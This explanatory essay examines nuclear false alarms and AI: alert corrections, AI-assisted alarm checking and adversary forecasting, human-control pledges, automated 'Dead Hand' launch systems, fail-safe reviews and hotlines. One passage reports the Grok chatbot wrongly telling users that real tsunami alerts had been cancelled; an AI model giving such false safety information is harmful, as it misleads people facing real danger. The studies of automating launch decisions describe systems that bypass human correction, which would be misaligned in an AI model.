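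Three days later, the Japanese broadcaster NHK sent out a false alert about a North Korean missile and corrected it within about five minutes. Much of Hawaii's delay was therefore avoidable. The Hawaiian agency later began requiring two people to send an alert and prepared a correction in advance. Both changes were easy to make. The second person may prevent a false alert, and the prepared correction limits how long one lasts if it is sent.

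The alert did not enter the military warning system, so it is evidence of public confusion but provides little evidence of how close anyone came to a nuclear launch. In a severe crisis, though, an opponent that saw a country's whole population taking shelter might think that country's government was about to attack and expected retaliation.

A retraction needs authentication as much as a warning does. During real tsunami alerts around the Pacific in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled, according to Beaty. A forger could send a false cancellation on purpose. Beaty recommends signing the all-clear and sending it as deliberately as the alarm. Armed forces could also prepare for their own mistakes by drafting in advance a message to the other side about an accidental launch.

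### What AI could add to the checks

AI may also help catch false alarms. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Another system could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. A third could check a sensor's readings for patterns that suggest a fault. This might have helped with several past alarms.

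Messmer, writing for Chatham House, hopes to gain extra time, and the false-alarm model of Barrett and colleagues gives an idea of how much that could help. In a 30-day crisis in which every alarm looked like a submarine attack, halving the average time needed to resolve an alarm would cut the chance of one outlasting the leaders' deadline from 92 per cent to about two-thirds. Doubling the time leaders have to decide has the same effect in this model.

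That assumes the faster answers are right. Suppose AI settled every alarm immediately but wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 20. Over the same month, it would have about a 27 per cent chance of confirming at least one attack that was not happening. Officers might also find a confirmed warning harder to doubt than an unresolved one. Messmer points out that neural networks, the kind of AI behind most recent progress, reach conclusions in ways that are hard to explain, so an officer may be unable to see why the system is wrong.

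Armed forces may also use the time saved to act sooner. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and that humans would keep authority. Cotton has also called for research into the cascading risks AI could bring to nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*.

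Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, supports a different use. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he wants AI to predict how an adversary would respond to a strike. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on China's Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input, and humans would make every decision.

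Such a forecast could prevent a war if it alerted planners to a danger they had overlooked. A 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation should alarm anyone. But nobody can check these figures against experience, because no country has ever bombed a Chinese naval base in a war between nuclear powers. Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary better than humans can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. It is hard to find out whether it can, because good results in tests on smaller crises might not carry over to a nuclear one. Until someone shows that they do, a figure such as 68 per cent may look more reliable than it is.

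Specialists are more divided than these doubts suggest. Lin (2025) found that most recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons was negative and thought the concerns had some basis, but argued for weighing the drawbacks against the benefits. A speaker in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* considered AI suitable for almost all of nuclear command and control, except for releasing weapons automatically. The case for using AI is strongest for narrow tasks with plenty of test data, such as spotting a faulty sensor, and much weaker for judging what an enemy intends.

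### More time to decide

Leaders can also gain time without new technology by deciding in advance not to launch on warning. The same model shows the effect of this decision if staff still need an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm.

| Time available before leaders must decide | Chance that at least one alarm in a 30-day crisis outlasts it |
|---|---|
| About 3 minutes | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 31% |
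| 30 minutes | 0.1% |

The last figure is probably too low because the model assumes that very persistent alarms are extremely rare, but the direction is still clear. After half an hour, whether the missiles had landed would also be better evidence than any sensor could give.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, said that the United States kept the ability to launch during an attack but did not rely on it. A president who believes a false warning could therefore still launch. Removing the option entirely would give better protection, and a country with many missiles on submarines would lose the least by doing so.

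In the border war, more time for a nuclear decision would help if the other side mistook a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear attack. It would not have helped the commanders who were considering that strike, because their decision was not a nuclear one.

### Pledges of human control

Most diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has concerned who decides to use the weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the two countries' first such statement, as Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also included the point about human control.

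Messmer describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, but the wording is narrower and would not rule out a launch based on a false AI-written report. The 2022 posture review went further by requiring a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision.

The commitments also differ in legal force:

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal status |
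|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | Policy that a later administration can change |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement, with no treaty or inspections |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's decisions | Law, but only as a statement of policy |
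| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | Military AI in general, then AI in nuclear command systems | Recommendations |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Major military action | Spoken account by a US official |

The defence act, which Biden signed in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It names three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The second is especially relevant to forged orders. But the provision sets no penalty and bans no particular system. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu, Senator Ed Markey and others would have denied federal money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Guerra (2025) also argued for putting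 human control into federal law.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 on military AI in December 2024. A year later it adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which called for human control. The United States and Russia voted against the second resolution, even though US law contained a similar principle.

The diplomatic setting worsened in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February, and the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. In September, Lieu and Markey urged President Trump to get Xi to commit to human control of nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026).

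Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

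Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments have disavowed AI launch decisions fairly easily but have not formally renounced them. It proposes looking for cooperation on AI where traditional arms control has stalled. It argues that military organisations absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years.

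A formal promise would also need clearer terms. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and notes that nobody has agreed on definitions.

### Why a state might automate its threats

A state might also have a reason to give up human control deliberately. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation after a successful first strike. It may still exist in some form. Once switched on, the system checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Because it required real explosions, a false missile warning alone should not have triggered it.

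*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) studies how automation could be used more aggressively, to make nuclear threats more believable. Such threats are hard to believe when the opponent also has nuclear weapons, because carrying them out could be suicidal. Strategists compare this kind of confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver now has to swerve. Handing a nuclear threat to a computer could likewise force the opponent to back down.

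Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he decides whether to strike, and in the other an AI system will launch if Russian early warning detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Western intelligence confirms the threat in both versions.

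| Participants | Effect of automation on belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Effect on willingness to defy it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | Up 12 percentage points | Lower; strong opposition to defying it rose from 11% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant effect |
| 117 British MPs, 2024 | No significant effect; about 39% in both versions | Down 9 percentage points |

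Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for an automated threat, or may have thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The sample was small, and each MP saw both versions, which could have encouraged them to look for a difference. In a real crisis, the target might also doubt that the system was switched on.

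The results are mixed, but they suggest that automation could be tempting. The system must be hard to stop if it is to frighten an opponent, and this also removes the chance to correct an error. If a spoofed radar track looked like NATO aircraft, there might be no officer to question it and no leader who could choose to wait. The first group of participants rated an accidental launch 13 percentage points more likely under automation, but the MPs did not see this added danger. Their view is less reassuring because politicians would approve such a system.

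In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to prepare for an adversary that adopts automation, though they do not recommend adopting it. They note that Russia has not made a human-control pledge like those of the United States, China, Britain and France. They also discuss two American writers who want the United States to build its own Dead Hand for defence.

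### Fail-safe reviews

A government cannot protect against AI errors in its nuclear forces if it does not know where it is using AI. Fail-safe reviews are meant to find such weaknesses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

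The United States carried out a review of its nuclear safeguards in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. Former officials credit the first review with persuading the navy to fit its missile submarines with locks, so that a crew cannot fire without a code from outside. This is modest evidence that reviews can lead to changes the armed forces would not have made on their own.

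Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI. She questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments. Older reviews could assume that systems worked largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but those assumptions may not hold for AI.

A useful review would follow a false report through the whole organisation. For example, reviewers could plant an invented cargo identification in an exercise and record who questioned it and how long that took. Reviews should include ordinary intelligence offices, since the report on the Chinese ship began far from any nuclear system. The main weakness of reviews is secrecy, because a government may hide the findings from the public and other countries. It may also ignore them, and a review held every few years can miss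 AI tools that staff adopt in between.

### Hotlines, launch notices and incident agreements

If an error gets past the earlier safeguards and military forces move, the remaining safeguards have to influence how the other side responds. A hotline lets a government ask about an alarming act or explain one. A launch notice prevents a missile test from looking like an attack, and an incident agreement sets rules for encounters between ships or aircraft.

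| Countries | Direct communication | Notice of missile launches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Leaders' hotline since 1963; nuclear risk reduction centres since 1987 | Agreement of 1988 on long-range and submarine missiles | Much less military contact than before |
| United States and China | Leaders' and defence telephone links; new channels planned in 2026 | No general agreement between the two | Calls may go unanswered |
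| India and Pakistan | Military hotline since 1971, and a line between foreign ministries | Agreement of 2005 on ballistic missile tests | Cruise missiles not covered |

The American-Russian arrangements were separate from New START and outlasted it. The 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of a launch and has no expiry date. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue to give these notices. The two countries also have a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Their leaders' hotline has always carried text, which gives officials time to translate and think, and avoids the risk of an imitated voice.

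An older agreement between Washington and Moscow, from 1971, applies directly to spoofing. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. Both governments have therefore already accepted that they have an interest in hearing about each other's false alarms.

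For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian officers and Americans monitored missile-warning data together at a centre in Colorado, in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm. The two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow but never did. A shared centre could help if one country had a faulty display, but it would be less useful if both sides were looking at the same corrupted data.

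American and Chinese leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and their armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement had few details. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said only that the memorandum would come "as soon as possible". These plans are sensible, but they can help in a crisis only if both sides are willing to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

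India and Pakistan offer better evidence that hotlines can work. On 10 May 2025, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to a ceasefire starting that day. Pakistan had threatened in April to suspend all its agreements with India, but on 1 January 2026 the two governments still exchanged their annual lists of nuclear sites that neither may attack. They also have agreements on military exercises and aircraft near the border. Yet when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in 2022, it apparently did not immediately use the hotline to warn Pakistan. The 2005 agreement on giving notice of ballistic missile tests did not apply, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile.

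A launch notice is useless if it does not reach the people watching the screens, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. A hotline has a similar limit, because a government that believes a forgery does not know it has a mistake to explain. Calling before acting is therefore more useful. In the border war, a commander could ask the general's government about the dawn attack while the launchers were still in their garrisons. A denial alone might not convince him, but the government could offer something he could check, such as keeping its brigades in the open until a satellite had passed.
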